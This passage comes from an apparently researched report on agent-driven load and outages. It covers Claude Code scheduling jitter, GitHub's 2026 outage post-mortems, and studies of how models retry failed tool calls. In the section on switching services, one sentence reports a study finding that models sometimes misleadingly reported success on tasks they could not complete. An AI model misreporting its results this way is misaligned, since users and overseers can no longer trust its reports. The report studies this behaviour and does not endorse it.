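Claude Code's schedulers can start work without waiting for a user to type. In an open session, a user can ask for a prompt to run every ten minutes, every hour or every morning at nine, or let the model choose the interval. Round times are the obvious choice. Anthropic points out that if every task ran exactly on schedule, many sessions would call the API at the same moment, so Claude Code shifts the tasks' start times.

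The rule changed during 2026. In March, *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026) described a delay of up to a tenth of a recurring task's period, with a maximum of 15 minutes. A later version, in Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, raised this to half the interval and the maximum to 30 minutes. The current rule keeps those limits but exempts tasks that run every five minutes. The longest possible delay for some common schedules has therefore changed as follows:

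| Schedule | March 2026 | Later version | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes | none |
| Every 10 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hourly | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Daily | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Suppose 10,000 open sessions each have a task set for the start of every hour. Without a delay, all 10,000 tasks come due in the same second. If the delays are evenly distributed, the March rule spreads the tasks over six minutes, at about 28 starts a second, and the current rule spreads them over half an hour, at between five and six a second. An evenly spaced task has the same delay on every run, which is the kind of fixed offset Amazon prefers for scheduled work.

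The exemption for five-minute tasks shows that spreading requests out can increase processing. The API can cache its processed copy of a conversation for five minutes, so it doesn't have to process the same text again. A run exactly five minutes after the last one would just miss the cache, so Claude Code starts each run 15 seconds sooner. This reduces the work per run, but without a random or task-specific delay, five-minute tasks in different sessions may again start together.

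A one-time task scheduled for the hour or half hour starts up to 90 seconds early. One scheduled for any other minute starts on time, and Anthropic suggests 9:03 instead of 9:00 to users who need exact timing. This avoids congestion as long as they don't all choose the same minute.

Claude Code's desktop app has a separate scheduler. An older version of Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* describes a fixed delay of up to ten minutes for each task, and the current version describes the delay as a few minutes.

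The schedulers also avoid accumulating missed runs. According to Anthropic, if a computer sleeps through six days of a daily task, the desktop app runs the task once when the computer wakes and discards the older runs. A task inside an open session waits until the current turn ends, then runs once no matter how many start times it missed. The desktop app may also skip a run if the previous one is still in progress.

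In an overload, this lowers demand, because slower answers lengthen each turn and fewer scheduled runs start. But catch-up runs can create a small thundering herd. If many people open their laptops at nine on Monday, the runs missed over the weekend can all start around then.

Other limits keep forgotten tasks from accumulating. A session can hold at most 50 scheduled tasks, and recurring ones expire after seven days. Neither limit prevents many sessions from starting work at the same time, so the offsets still matter.

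### Limits that release everyone at once

A rate limiter can synchronise agents that started at different times. Suppose 100 agents share a GitHub account with an allowance of 5,000 requests an hour, and each makes two requests a minute at unrelated times. Together they send 200 requests a minute and use up the allowance in 25 minutes. If they all wait for GitHub's reset time, they pause for 35 minutes and then send their next requests at the same moment.

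Before the limit took effect, GitHub was receiving about three requests a second from this group. At the reset it receives 100 at once, the maximum it allows. If the agents have more work, the cycle repeats every hour. The limiter has kept the average to 83 requests a minute, as intended, but has turned a steady flow into bursts. A small random delay after the reset would spread out the first requests, and a client that paced itself at 83 a minute from the start would avoid the long pause.

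A token bucket doesn't release a whole hour's allowance at once, but clients can still retry at the same moment if the server refuses them together and gives them all the same Retry-After value. Clients also share the bucket, so one agent with a large job can empty it, and another that has sent only a few requests then receives a 429. Slowing down does little to help the second agent, because its requests weren't causing the shortage.

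This can happen within a single Claude Code session. The main model can start subagents, additional model sessions that each handle part of a task. By default, up to 20 can run at once, and they can start their own subagents, up to three layers deep. Subagents using the same API key share its limits. Anthropic advises users whose key keeps hitting its limit to run fewer subagents and tools in parallel, because every retry counts toward the same limit.

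A limit reset can also restart work without a person. Claude subscriptions have a session limit, and a user who reaches it would normally have to come back and tell the agent to continue. People come back at different times, which spreads out the restarts as jitter would. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) describes a new option for the desktop app to continue automatically once the limit resets. Different subscribers may still reach their limits and resume at different times, but several interrupted sessions on one account can now all resume at the reset.

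## What caused the overloads seen in services that agents use?

Coding agents use GitHub to store code, propose changes and run tests. GitHub's own AI coding assistant, Copilot, runs on the same systems. In a March 2026 post on its recent outages, GitHub said it publishes a summary of every incident that degrades its services. Several of these summaries are detailed enough to separate what started an overload from what enlarged or prolonged it.

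### The outage of 17 August 2026

On 17 August 2026, GitHub was partly down for 7 hours and 47 minutes. At the worst point, about 20 percent of requests to its website and APIs failed, along with about half of all downloads of archives and raw files. GitHub (2026) posted an analysis on its status page at 21:15 UTC, the minute the outage ended.

The overload at GitHub began when traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States. GitHub runs small helper programs, called sidecars, next to its services to handle their network traffic, and one sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaler, which is meant to add capacity as load rises, did not respond because its policy tracked the main service but did not track the sidecar's limits. The overload spread until four load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, could not take more network traffic.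 Authentication depended on them, so logins and permission checks slowed down or failed across many services.

GitHub's gateway retried the failed requests, which overloaded the internal load balancers further. Engineers moved some traffic to a data centre in Northern Virginia and paused the load-balancing software on all four saturated machines at once. Service improved immediately, and most products were working by 16:36. GitHub doesn't explain why the pause helped so much. The pause may have discarded waiting requests, as restarting an overloaded server does.

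Copilot took until 21:02 to recover. Programs that use Copilot need an access token from GitHub's Copilot Token Service. Late replies from one internal address triggered a dormant bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. After one failed token operation, the editor could send many extra requests and enter a retry loop. Traffic to the token service rose from its normal 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000.

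*Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, a post on the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity, points out that GitHub's engineers couldn't fix the editor on users' computers during an outage. They had to act on the servers instead, so they reduced the gateway's retries, refused token requests at the load balancers with a 403 (a refusal to authorise the request), and then let traffic back in gradually. The 403 apparently didn't set off the loop.

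### Demand, capacity and retry code

The outage had causes of all three kinds, at different stages:

| Stage | What happened | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Traffic reached a new peak | Demand |
| Trigger | A sidecar reached its limit and did not scale | Capacity, because of a faulty autoscaling policy |
| Spread | Four load balancers filled up and authentication failed | Capacity |
| Spread | The gateway's retries overloaded internal load balancers | Retry code |
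| Delay | VS Code's loop raised token traffic about tenfold | Retry code |

Most services recovered about three hours after the outage began, but the token service took almost four and a half hours longer. The clearest effect of the retry code was therefore to prolong the outage, though mainly for one product. The token service stayed overloaded after the data centre had recovered, which fits the definition of a metastable failure. GitHub doesn't estimate how soon the token service would have recovered without the bug.

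Surfing Complexity notes that the gateway and VS Code retried independently, but there is a traffic figure only for VS Code's retries. Without one for the gateway, it is unclear whether its retries turned a local fault into a widespread one or only made a widespread one somewhat worse.

At 20:08, while some applications still couldn't authenticate, GitHub said in a status update that Copilot was working normally through its command-line tool and the GitHub App. If those two programs used the same token service as the failing applications, the difference probably came from how each client handled failure. But they may have reached Copilot by another route, and GitHub's analysis doesn't show which explanation is right.

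### The other outages in August

GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests, had an outage of 10 hours and 42 minutes on 6 August. In its August availability report, GitHub (2026) traces the outage to a routine software deployment, though not to a fault in the new software. Replacing the running copies of the software briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic shifted to other sites that were already close to their limits.

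As the service recovered, a bug gave runners jobs that GitHub had already revoked. The runners kept retrying those jobs instead of taking valid ones, so the backlog grew. Unlike VS Code's retries, which flooded a server with requests, these retries caused harm by tying up runners. Suppose 1,000 runners normally have enough work for 900. If 200 get stuck on revoked jobs, the other 800 can't keep up, and the queue grows even though demand hasn't risen. In the stability rule of Huang and colleagues, such a fault reduces capacity without changing the load.

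GitHub's internal rate limits also slowed the recovery, and engineers had to raise them. Rate limits normally protect a service, but they can slow it down when it has a backlog to clear.

An outage on 26 August, which lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes, had no reported retry problem. A burst of events reached GitHub Actions at the daily peak, when a shared database was already near its limit. Queries slowed down, the database became saturated, and jobs failed to start. GitHub blames the lack of an automatic "circuit breaker", its term for code that throttles incoming work when the database shows early signs of stress. This is closer to admission control than to the client-side breakers described earlier. Engineers set the throttle limits by hand. The first limits were slightly too high to protect the database, and engineers later had to raise the limits slowly as it recovered.

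Ordinary code may still have made this overload worse. When a copy of the database falls behind, the service can send queries to the main database instead, which adds to its load. GitHub plans to limit this fallback but doesn't say how much it contributed to the overload that day.

The other two incidents in August began outside GitHub. On 20 August, a regional failure at a cloud provider delayed status updates for Copilot's cloud agent, and on 27 August the company serving a model called Kimi K3 had problems. GitHub names retries in two of the month's five incidents, and in both the retries enlarged or prolonged an outage that something else had started.

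### When the rate limiter is at fault

Rate limiters have also caused outages at GitHub. According to GitHub (2025), on 15 September 2025 engineers switched on a setting meant to relax the limits for some Copilot users. The setting put the limiter into an invalid state, and it rejected every request with a 403 for 25 minutes. GitHub reports no surge in demand, and service returned as soon as engineers reversed the change. The limiter therefore caused an outage without any overload, although clients that retried the rejected requests would have added to the traffic.

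An incident in February 2026, by contrast, did involve a surge in traffic. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that for 86 minutes, about half the VS Code users of Claude Opus 4.6, then new to Copilot, had agent turns fail. GitHub had set the rate limits too low for actual demand, and the problem appeared when European traffic rose the day after launch. The summary dates the incident to 10 February, but all the live updates are dated 6 February, so one date is wrong.

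The cause is also less clear than the summary suggests. The summary attributes the failures to low limits, but it also says that the model couldn't serve the volume of requests, and the live updates describe engineers adding capacity. If the model's servers had spare capacity, the limit was simply set too low. Otherwise, raising the limit alone would have moved the overload to those servers.

The most detailed case is from 9 April 2026. GitHub (2026), in the availability report for April, describes four waves of delays in starting sessions of Copilot's coding agent. A client update had raised requests to an internal address to three or four times their earlier level, so the service used up its allowance sooner. Then two bugs made this much worse:

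- The limiter was meant to restrict only the installation (one customer's copy of the app) that had exceeded its limit, but it restricted all users.
- A cache kept the service in its restricted state after the limit had expired, so the outage recurred.

About 84 percent of requests for new agent sessions were delayed. The longest waits reached 54 minutes, compared with a normal 15 to 40 seconds, and about 22,700 workflows started late or failed. The delayed work clearly belonged to agents, but the delays could occur without any agent making a bad choice. A similar fault occurred on 5 August, when an internal limit covered more traffic than GitHub intended. GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026) reports that every new cloud agent job was delayed for 52 minutes, until the limit's time window expired.

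These incidents support the claim that code can start trouble as well as prolong it, but they involve rate limiters and client updates. None of them shows retries starting an overload.

### Two accounts of 9 February

Client code can also multiply traffic when nothing has failed. On 9 February 2026, GitHub had two periods of trouble totalling 2 hours and 43 minutes. In its February availability report, GitHub (2026) attributes both to a change in how it cached users' settings, which caused a large number of simultaneous cache rewrites, a pattern known as a thundering herd.

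The March post, published the same day as that report, describes other causes. New versions of two popular applications, released in early February, accidentally sent more than ten times as many read requests to GitHub. The load grew gradually as people installed the updates. On Saturday 7 February, GitHub shortened the time between refreshes of its settings cache from 12 hours to two, so each entry could need refreshing six times as often. Low weekend traffic kept the system working until Monday, the usual peak, when the updated applications and the release of another AI model together overwhelmed a database that authentication depended on.

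According to the post, engineers soon found the cache change but took much longer to understand why read traffic kept rising, and this delay prolonged the incident. The post presents the two applications as just as important as the synchronised cache rewrites, which someone who read only the availability report would blame. The applications raised the number of requests per task in the earlier identity. The model often influences this factor, but here ordinary client code raised it by accident.

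### The case for growth

GitHub attributes its outages of 6 and 17 August mostly to growth. Its chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, calls them "capacity failures at their core" in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). Monthly commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August.

That is growth of about 20 percent a month. At that rate, a component with 50 percent more capacity than it needs would reach its limit in a little over two months. GitHub has many components, and overlooking just one can cause an outage. VS Code's retry bug and the incomplete autoscaling policy did no visible harm until demand outgrew capacity. With enough capacity on 17 August, authentication would not have failed, and VS Code would have had nothing to retry.

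Fedorov also writes that no code or configuration change caused either outage, but according to the status page, a "misconfigured policy" caused the failure to scale on 17 August. Both statements can be true if the mistake was already in the policy and nobody changed it that day. The policy was still a cause, and a correct one might have added the missing capacity in time. Fedorov's statement also has to be read narrowly for 6 August, when the contents of the deployment were harmless but deploying them reduced capacity.

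Growth explains the start of the 17 August outage well, but not the hours after 16:36. The token service would have needed more than ten times its normal capacity to answer 100,000 token requests a second. Demand growing at 20 percent a month takes about a year to increase tenfold, but the retry loop produced that increase in one afternoon. Accordingly, one of the two immediate changes that GitHub's Fedorov announced was to apply consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between its services.

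The growth explanation also had critics before August. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, calculated in spring 2026 that GitHub's load had risen only about 3.5 times in two years. Companies such as Vercel, Linear and Sentry were also growing at record rates because of AI, but they kept up. Google was already preparing for ten times as much code by July 2025, while GitHub started work on a tenfold increase in capacity only that October.

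This suggests that demand leads to outages only where planning or design falls short. But the comparison is rough, because Gergely has no load figures for the other companies and accepts that GitHub probably stores more data that is hard to spread across machines. GitHub was also moving between data centres at the time, and its growth sped up after he wrote.

### How much of the growth came from agents?

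In the spring, GitHub attributed its growth mainly to agents. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) reports that agentic development had accelerated sharply since late December 2025, and that by February the company was planning for 30 times its current scale. According to the post, agents add more load than a count of their actions suggests, because one pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) can involve code storage, permission checks, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. The post also lists retries as one of several ways that small inefficiencies add up under heavy load.

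Later figures support a large role for agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's estimate that agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to more than 40 percent. These numbers imply a total of roughly 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September, so agents accounted for more than half of the increase. People also started more pull requests, possibly because AI tools helped them work faster.

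An independent tracker, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), found agents' marks on 32.5 percent of the public pull requests it sampled through 27 September. Its estimate may differ from GitHub's because it can miss agents that leave no mark, and because GitHub's totals generally include private projects.

The commit figures are harder to compare. EconoTimes reports 7.38 billion commits in September, far above the 2.9 billion in Fedorov's August post, and 34.3 billion for the twelve months to September. But the twelve-month total could not have exceeded 29 billion if monthly commits had stayed at or below 1.4 billion through April and 2.9 billion from May through August. A difference in how GitHub counted commits is a more likely explanation than a surge late in August. The rise from 1.4 to 2.9 billion is safer evidence of growth because both numbers come from Fedorov's posts and he compares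 them himself.

GitHub is also preparing for many agents working at once. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a system built to let thousands of agents send changes to a single repository, or project store, at the same time. The day after the April failures, GitHub asked Copilot users to spread out their requests and avoid "large, concentrated waves" (*Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+*, 2026). Schedulers, parallel subagents or people starting work in the morning could all produce such waves, and GitHub didn't identify which did.

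### Whose requests were they?

Even if agents account for much of GitHub's growth, they may not have sent the traffic in a particular outage. GitHub hasn't published the share of the 17 August peak that came from agents. A person using the VS Code editor needs a Copilot token whether they want a suggestion for the next line or an agent to do a whole task. The loop therefore shows that client code can overload a service that agents depend on, but not that agents' requests made up the tenfold increase.

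The model's choices are easier to rule out as the source of the extra token requests. VS Code obtains tokens to reach Copilot, and GitHub traces the repeated requests to a bug in the editor, which changing the model would not have fixed.

The source of traffic in an overload can be uncertain, as it was on 27 April 2026. GitHub first suspected a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The later availability report describes anonymous scraping (automated copying of data) from more than 600,000 internet addresses, designed to get around the public rate limits. The scraping made up 30 percent of the day's search traffic and arrived within four hours. If other searches were spread evenly over the day, total search traffic in those hours was about three and a half times normal.

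Up to 65 percent of searches failed or timed out. Someone had evidently built the scraper to evade the limits, so neither a retry bug nor ordinary growth caused the failures. The scraper may have been collecting data for an AI system, but GitHub doesn't say so. Several scraping attacks also complicated the recovery on 17 August by hitting the addresses that serve code downloads.

### What post-mortems leave out

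A post-mortem, an engineering team's account of an outage, is usually the only public evidence of what happened inside a service. Early versions can be incomplete. Surfing Complexity says it would have been better for GitHub to label its same-day analysis of 17 August as preliminary and publish a fuller one weeks later. The same-day analysis has no diagram of the affected systems, doesn't describe how engineers diagnosed the fault, and leaves it unclear whether one sidecar or many reached their limits. GitHub was more cautious about the Actions outage earlier that month, saying in its availability report for July that it was still investigating because many factors were involved (GitHub, 2026).

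Post-mortems may also favour causes that engineers can see and fix, which would make code look more important than it is. The follow-up list for 17 August consists of scaling policies, limits, retries, monitoring and plans for moving traffic between regions. A retry bug is easier to record as a cause than a gradual change in how millions of people and agents use the service, because only the bug has an owner and someone who can correct it.

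Companies may also have the opposite incentive, because rapid growth is a more flattering explanation for an outage than poor planning or a faulty policy. Fedorov, however, writes that growth doesn't excuse the August outages. The two biases may not cancel out, and readers can't measure either from the reports alone.

GitHub's incident reports cover retries that contribute to an outage, but not the many times retries hide a brief fault from users, or retry loops that stop before anyone notices. The reports therefore can't show how often retries do more harm than good.

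GitHub has published only the total number of token requests for 17 August. A count by client that separated first attempts from repeats would show how much of the traffic came from VS Code's loop. Labels on requests sent during an agent's work would show how much of it agents had caused.

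## Which parts of the load does the model itself decide?

Code sends every request, but in ordinary traffic, when nothing has failed, the model's replies largely determine how many requests a task takes. This is the strongest argument against the claim.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers one week of activity by GitHub Copilot's coding agent in June 2026. The sample includes 3.2 million users in the United States, 13.5 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 775 million tool runs. That is about 56 model calls per session and almost exactly one tool run per model call.

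### How long the loop runs

Copilot runs the usual agent loop, in which the scaffold calls the model once for the user's message and again after each round of tool results. If the model makes *n* rounds of tool calls before it stops, the scaffold makes *n* + 1 model calls.

The one-to-one ratio follows from this design, and almost any model that calls one tool at a time would produce it. The length of the loop is better evidence of who controls the load, because the model usually decides when to stop. Only the first call in each turn follows directly from a user's message, and the other 87 percent of calls come from the loop.

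The median session had 15 model calls, but one in ten had more than 100. The study's detailed table gives a mean of 40.6, lower than the 56 implied by its totals, possibly because the totals cover more data than the distributions. The 7.8 percent of sessions long enough to need compaction made 37 percent of the model calls.

Harder tasks need longer loops with any model, so the traces can't show how much of this variation the model causes. A better test changes only the model and keeps the tasks and scaffold the same. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) did this with 537 financial research questions. Llama 4 Maverick made 1.7 tool calls per question, and GPT-4o Mini made 24.8. The scaffold handled rate-limit errors itself, so its retries probably don't explain the difference.

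Those models are old, and GPT-4o Mini often repeated calls that kept failing. But in *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls, while the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 and was less accurate. The best current models may differ less from each other.

The gap in the finance test is almost fifteenfold, larger than the elevenfold maximum from ten retries, and it can occur without an overload. Much smaller gaps can matter too. If a new model makes 40 percent more calls per task, demand on the earlier 300-request server could rise from 200 requests a second to 280. Retries that add seven percent can then put the server at risk of overload, even if nobody has changed the retry code.

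The scaffold still affects how much work each call takes. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave the same kinds of task to several agent programs. A run used about 153,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in Codex CLI and 12,000 in a minimal scaffold. A provider's load depends on the amount of text as well as the number of calls, so the scaffold can affect load as much as the model does, even when nothing fails.

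### Bursts and parallel calls

Copilot's traffic peaked during the day at four to five times its baseline and fell at night and at weekends. This pattern follows people's working hours, so neither the model nor the retry code explains it. The published figures don't show whether many sessions sent requests in the same second, which matters more for overload than the daily pattern does.

Within a session, models made few calls in parallel. About 63 percent of turns with several model calls had some overlap, but the median was 1.15 calls at a time. Models called tools in batches, 93 percent of which contained a single tool. Most of the rest contained two or three, and the largest contained 108.

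Those rare large batches can account for most of the requests. If ten sessions in a thousand each send 108 requests at once and the other 990 send one each, the ten send more than the rest combined. But most of Copilot's common tools read files, edit code or run commands in the user's own workspace, so many tool runs never reach a shared service. Batching can also reduce the load on the model's provider. If a model requests ten files together, the scaffold can return them all in one further model call instead of ten.

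Subagents add model calls because each one runs its own loop. According to Anthropic, the main model in Claude Code can launch a subagent without a permission prompt. Subagents run in the background by default, so the main model can keep working. Agent teams, in which several full sessions work together, are experimental and off by default.

### Repeating a failed call

When a tool fails, the scaffold often passes the error to the model, which can repeat the call, change it, try something else or stop. In the Copilot traces, about 9 percent of turns contained long sequences of failures and retries. These turns typically had 36 model calls, compared with one to nine for other types of turn.

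Turns with a failure seem to have made about 40 percent of all model calls, based on weighting each type of turn's typical number of calls by its share of turns. This estimate is rough because it uses medians, and long turns have more chances to include a failure. Still, failures seem to account for much of the load that the model controls.

Most of these failures probably don't create a retry storm. The study describes failed builds, wrong assumptions and missing dependencies. A build that fails because of a programming mistake doesn't become more likely to fail when other agents run their own builds. But if a shared software package service went down, builds could fail in thousands of sessions, and the models' attempts to fix them could add to its load.

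*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how open models respond to a single temporary error. The correct response was to repeat the same call, which typical retry code would have done every time. Five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated it in at most 37 percent of cases, and one never did.

Other studies find too much repetition. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call at least once in 30 to 45 percent of tasks when it planned one step at a time. A model can do this and still give up on calls that would have worked, because the repeats counted here include those made after empty results, where trying again is usually useless.

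The scaffold influences both how often a model repeats calls and how it reacts to errors. When Gemini-3-Flash planned further ahead, the share of tasks with repeated calls fell to between 2 and 6 percent. Woo and colleagues found that models reacted differently to the same error and advice when the scaffold placed that text elsewhere in the conversation.

Unlike an automatic retry, a retry chosen by the model needs another model call, which in the Copilot traces took a median of 5.3 seconds and included a median of 68,000 input tokens. The delay works like a short backoff for the failing service, and because it varies from call to call, it also adds some jitter. But each of these retries makes extra work for the model's provider.

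### When code takes the decision away

Li's experiments show what happens when code retries before the model can decide whether to. In 25,930 simulated runs, agents published posts, charged customers, sent emails and started deployments. Li injected faults such as timeouts, then checked whether the agents had completed each action exactly once.

In cases where an agent could find out what had happened by checking the service immediately, the choice of model accounted for 53 percent of the explained variation in duplicate actions across eight models in one scaffold. In a separate comparison of four agent programs, the choice of program accounted for only 3 percent. These results seem to contradict the view that code matters most.

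But Li also tested code that retried calls up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate limits before passing the error to the model. Of the tasks with faults, four models completed between 59 and 79 percent exactly once without that code, and between 48 and 51 percent with it. The differences between models almost disappeared when code handled the retries. The agent programs probably mattered so little because they left these failures to the model.

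The study measures duplicate actions, which are only loosely related to congestion. After a timeout, the stronger models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it, so they could send two requests where a blind retry sends one. Checking first protects customers from double charges but adds traffic to a service that may already be overloaded.

Li's agents could also choose how long to wait. In one test, 123 agents waited at least a minute before repeating an action, and nearly all of them used a delay stated in the tool's documentation. If a thousand agents timed out together and each followed the same two-minute instruction, they would retry at the same time, as clients do when they receive the same Retry-After value. The clock in Li's test was simulated, so waiting had no downside for the agents, and they might be less willing to wait in real use.

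### A label can change the retry rate

An idempotency key is a label that a client attaches to an operation so that the service performs it only once. If the client retries with the same key, the service returns the original result. The retry still counts towards the offered load, but it usually takes less work because the service doesn't repeat the operation, such as a test run.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models use these keys correctly. In October 2026, it collected 1,728 decisions on four software tasks, such as creating an issue or starting an automated test, with the models' reasoning turned off. In each case the original call had timed out, and the model had to choose one action.

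In the first experiment, the prompt stated that reusing the original key was safe. Some versions also showed a second key that was not valid for the operation. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the second key "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

The label also changed how many requests Luna would have sent. With the misleading "recovery" label, it retried 21 times, 11 of them with the wrong key, and didn't retry 19 times. With the other label, it retried 39 times. The "recovery" label therefore made duplicates more likely but nearly halved the retry traffic.

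A second experiment offered the models no key and varied the order of the possible actions. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 were 17 to 27 percentage points less likely to retry when "retry" came first in the list. With one version of the prompt, Terra retried in 79 percent of decisions when "retry" came first and in 96.5 percent when it came later.

Such differences could grow over repeated failures. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, and the model repeats a failed call with probability *q*, without any limit, the average number of attempts is

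$$a = 1 + pq + (pq)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - pq}.$$

If the service rejects everything, *p* = 1. A model that repeats the call 37 percent of the time then makes 1.6 attempts on average. At 79 percent it makes 4.8, and at 96.5 percent about 29. Without the first attempt, the last two figures are about 3.8 and 28 retries. Reordering a list could therefore increase retry traffic more than sevenfold, if the model were equally likely to retry after every failure.

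That assumption is probably wrong, because a model can see its earlier failures and change course. *RetryBench* tested only one decision at a time, which can be a poor guide to behavior in longer tasks. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem unresolved in all 128 decisions. But in Li's longer tasks, where a timed-out request could still take effect later, the same model duplicated the action in 65 percent of cases. The tasks and settings also differed, so the number of decisions may not explain the whole gap.

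The model chooses whether to retry, but the scaffold's developer usually writes the prompt and orders the options, so the developer can change how often the model makes that choice without touching the retry code.

### Choosing another service

A model can also respond to a failure by switching to another service. If one website refuses a request, the model may try another that has the same information, whereas ordinary retry code usually tries the same address again. Switching relieves the failing service but moves the load to the alternative, which may also become overloaded if many agents choose it.

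There is little evidence on how often models switch to another service when a tool fails. Woo and colleagues list benchmarks in which a model may need to switch to an equivalent tool. But Li notes that most tests of tool failures score whether the agent finishes the task. These tests don't track how much traffic agents move from one service to another. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) found that when a task couldn't be completed, models sometimes kept trying and then misleadingly reported success.

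Code or the user usually makes the switch when it involves the model's own provider. Copilot's "auto mode" can move a session to another model when the current one is rate-limited. About 6.4 percent of sessions changed models, mostly in response to errors or rate limits. The new model can't reuse the conversation as processed by the old one, so on average only 8 percent of the input came from the cache after a switch, compared with 55 percent at the start of a turn with the same model. The new model therefore has to process about twice as much text for a conversation of the same length, so a switch can relieve one model while adding more work to another.

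### Choosing when to come back

Claude Code's self-paced loop gives the model the most direct control over timing. A user can ask it to keep checking something, such as whether tests have passed, without giving an interval. After each check, the model chooses a delay between one minute and one hour. According to Anthropic, it waits briefly when a build is about to finish and longer when nothing is happening.

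The model's choice of how long to wait between checks can change the load sixtyfold. Ignoring the time each check takes, 10,000 sessions start about 167 checks a second if each waits one minute between checks, but fewer than three a second if each waits an hour. Each check can involve several model calls and requests to other services.

The scheduler's jitter doesn't apply to these loops. This probably matters less than it would for fixed schedules, because the delay begins when the last check ends, and sessions that started at different times tend to stay apart. But a shared event can synchronize them. If a thousand sessions are notified at the same moment that a service will return in ten minutes, and the model in each one chooses to check then, nothing in the scheduler spreads out the checks. Game experiments can help show whether copies of a model make such similar choices.

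Where Claude Code's Monitor tool is available, the model can also run a background script that reports changes as they happen, instead of starting a new round every few minutes to check for them. This can greatly reduce the number of model calls, but if the script checks a website every second, the website may receive more requests than before.

### Retry code that models write

A model can decide how retry code behaves by writing the code itself. For example, it might write a command that retries a file download every second until it succeeds. If the model also sets the command's time limit to ten minutes, the longest Claude Code allows, the website hosting the file could receive 600 requests from what the scaffold counts as one tool run.

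The effect lasts longer when the code becomes part of a product. Agents started more than 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, and some of that code presumably calls other services. If a model leaves out backoff or a retry limit, the code may cause an outage months later, when no model is involved. An engineer would then correctly trace the outage to ordinary code, even though a model's output determined how that code retries.

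No one appears to have published a test of how well models write retry code. The closest evidence concerns agent projects in general. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches source code for loops that can call models or tools repeatedly without an effective limit. The program scanned 6,549 projects and reported 74 suspected cases. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

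In one of these, the code kept calling the model as long as each reply included a request for another web search. It had no limit on time or number of searches, so only the model's reply could end the loop. Fewer than one percent of the projects had confirmed cases, but the search for these loops may have missed others. It also showed that the loops could run indefinitely, but not how often they did.

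### How far the scaffold's limits reach

The usual reply is that the model makes these choices only within limits set by code. Several such limits do exist:

| Model's choice | Limit | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a turn | about 100 in Joshi's program | 6.6 model calls on average in Copilot |
| Work in parallel | 20 subagents in Claude Code by default | 1.15 model calls at once in Copilot (median) |
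| Wait in a self-paced loop | one minute to one hour | not published |
| Duration of a self-paced loop | seven days | not published |

The first two rows compare different programs, so they give only a rough idea of how much freedom the model has. Still, the limits are far above ordinary use, since a turn could become about fifteen times longer than Copilot's average before reaching a limit of 100 steps. The limits stop runaway sessions, but a new model could still make several times as many calls as the last one without reaching them.

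If the model in a self-paced loop neither schedules another check nor ends the loop, Claude Code wakes it once more after about 20 minutes, then stops the loop if the model again does neither. But a model that keeps choosing the minimum interval of one minute could make up to about 10,000 checks before the loop expires.

These limits also apply to each session separately, so 10,000 sessions could each check the same service every minute and create a heavy load without breaking any rule. Only something that tracks the combined traffic, such as a rate limiter at the service, can prevent that. Scaffolds can restrict individual retries more closely, for example by checking whether an action has already succeeded before allowing a repeat. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced duplicate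 actions. But the check is itself a request, so it may not reduce traffic.

The model has least control when its own provider is overloaded. If the provider can't answer, the client's code has to decide whether to wait, retry or give up, because the model can't. The model's earlier choices still affect how many sessions and subagents are waiting, but the code determines how often they retry. When a website or tool fails but the provider still works, the model can keep making decisions throughout the overload.

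## What do experiments that ask a model for one choice per round find?

When many agents use the same crowded service, a choice that is sensible for one agent can be harmful if all the others make it too. Researchers study this problem with games such as El Farol, in which each player makes one choice per round and any crowding comes from those choices and the rules.

Most of these experiments run for many rounds. In each round, a program sends every model the rules and usually some history of earlier rounds, collects one move from each, and works out the scores.

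### The El Farol problem and the minority game

In the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994, 100 customers decide independently each week whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. They know past attendance but not what the others will do this week. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), a customer who goes gains a fixed amount if the bar has room and loses a fixed amount if it is overcrowded.

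If everyone believes the same forecast, it will be wrong. For example, if all 100 customers expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed. Arthur gave each simulated customer several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as averaging recent weeks, and each customer followed whichever rule had worked best so far. Attendance fluctuated around an average of about 60.

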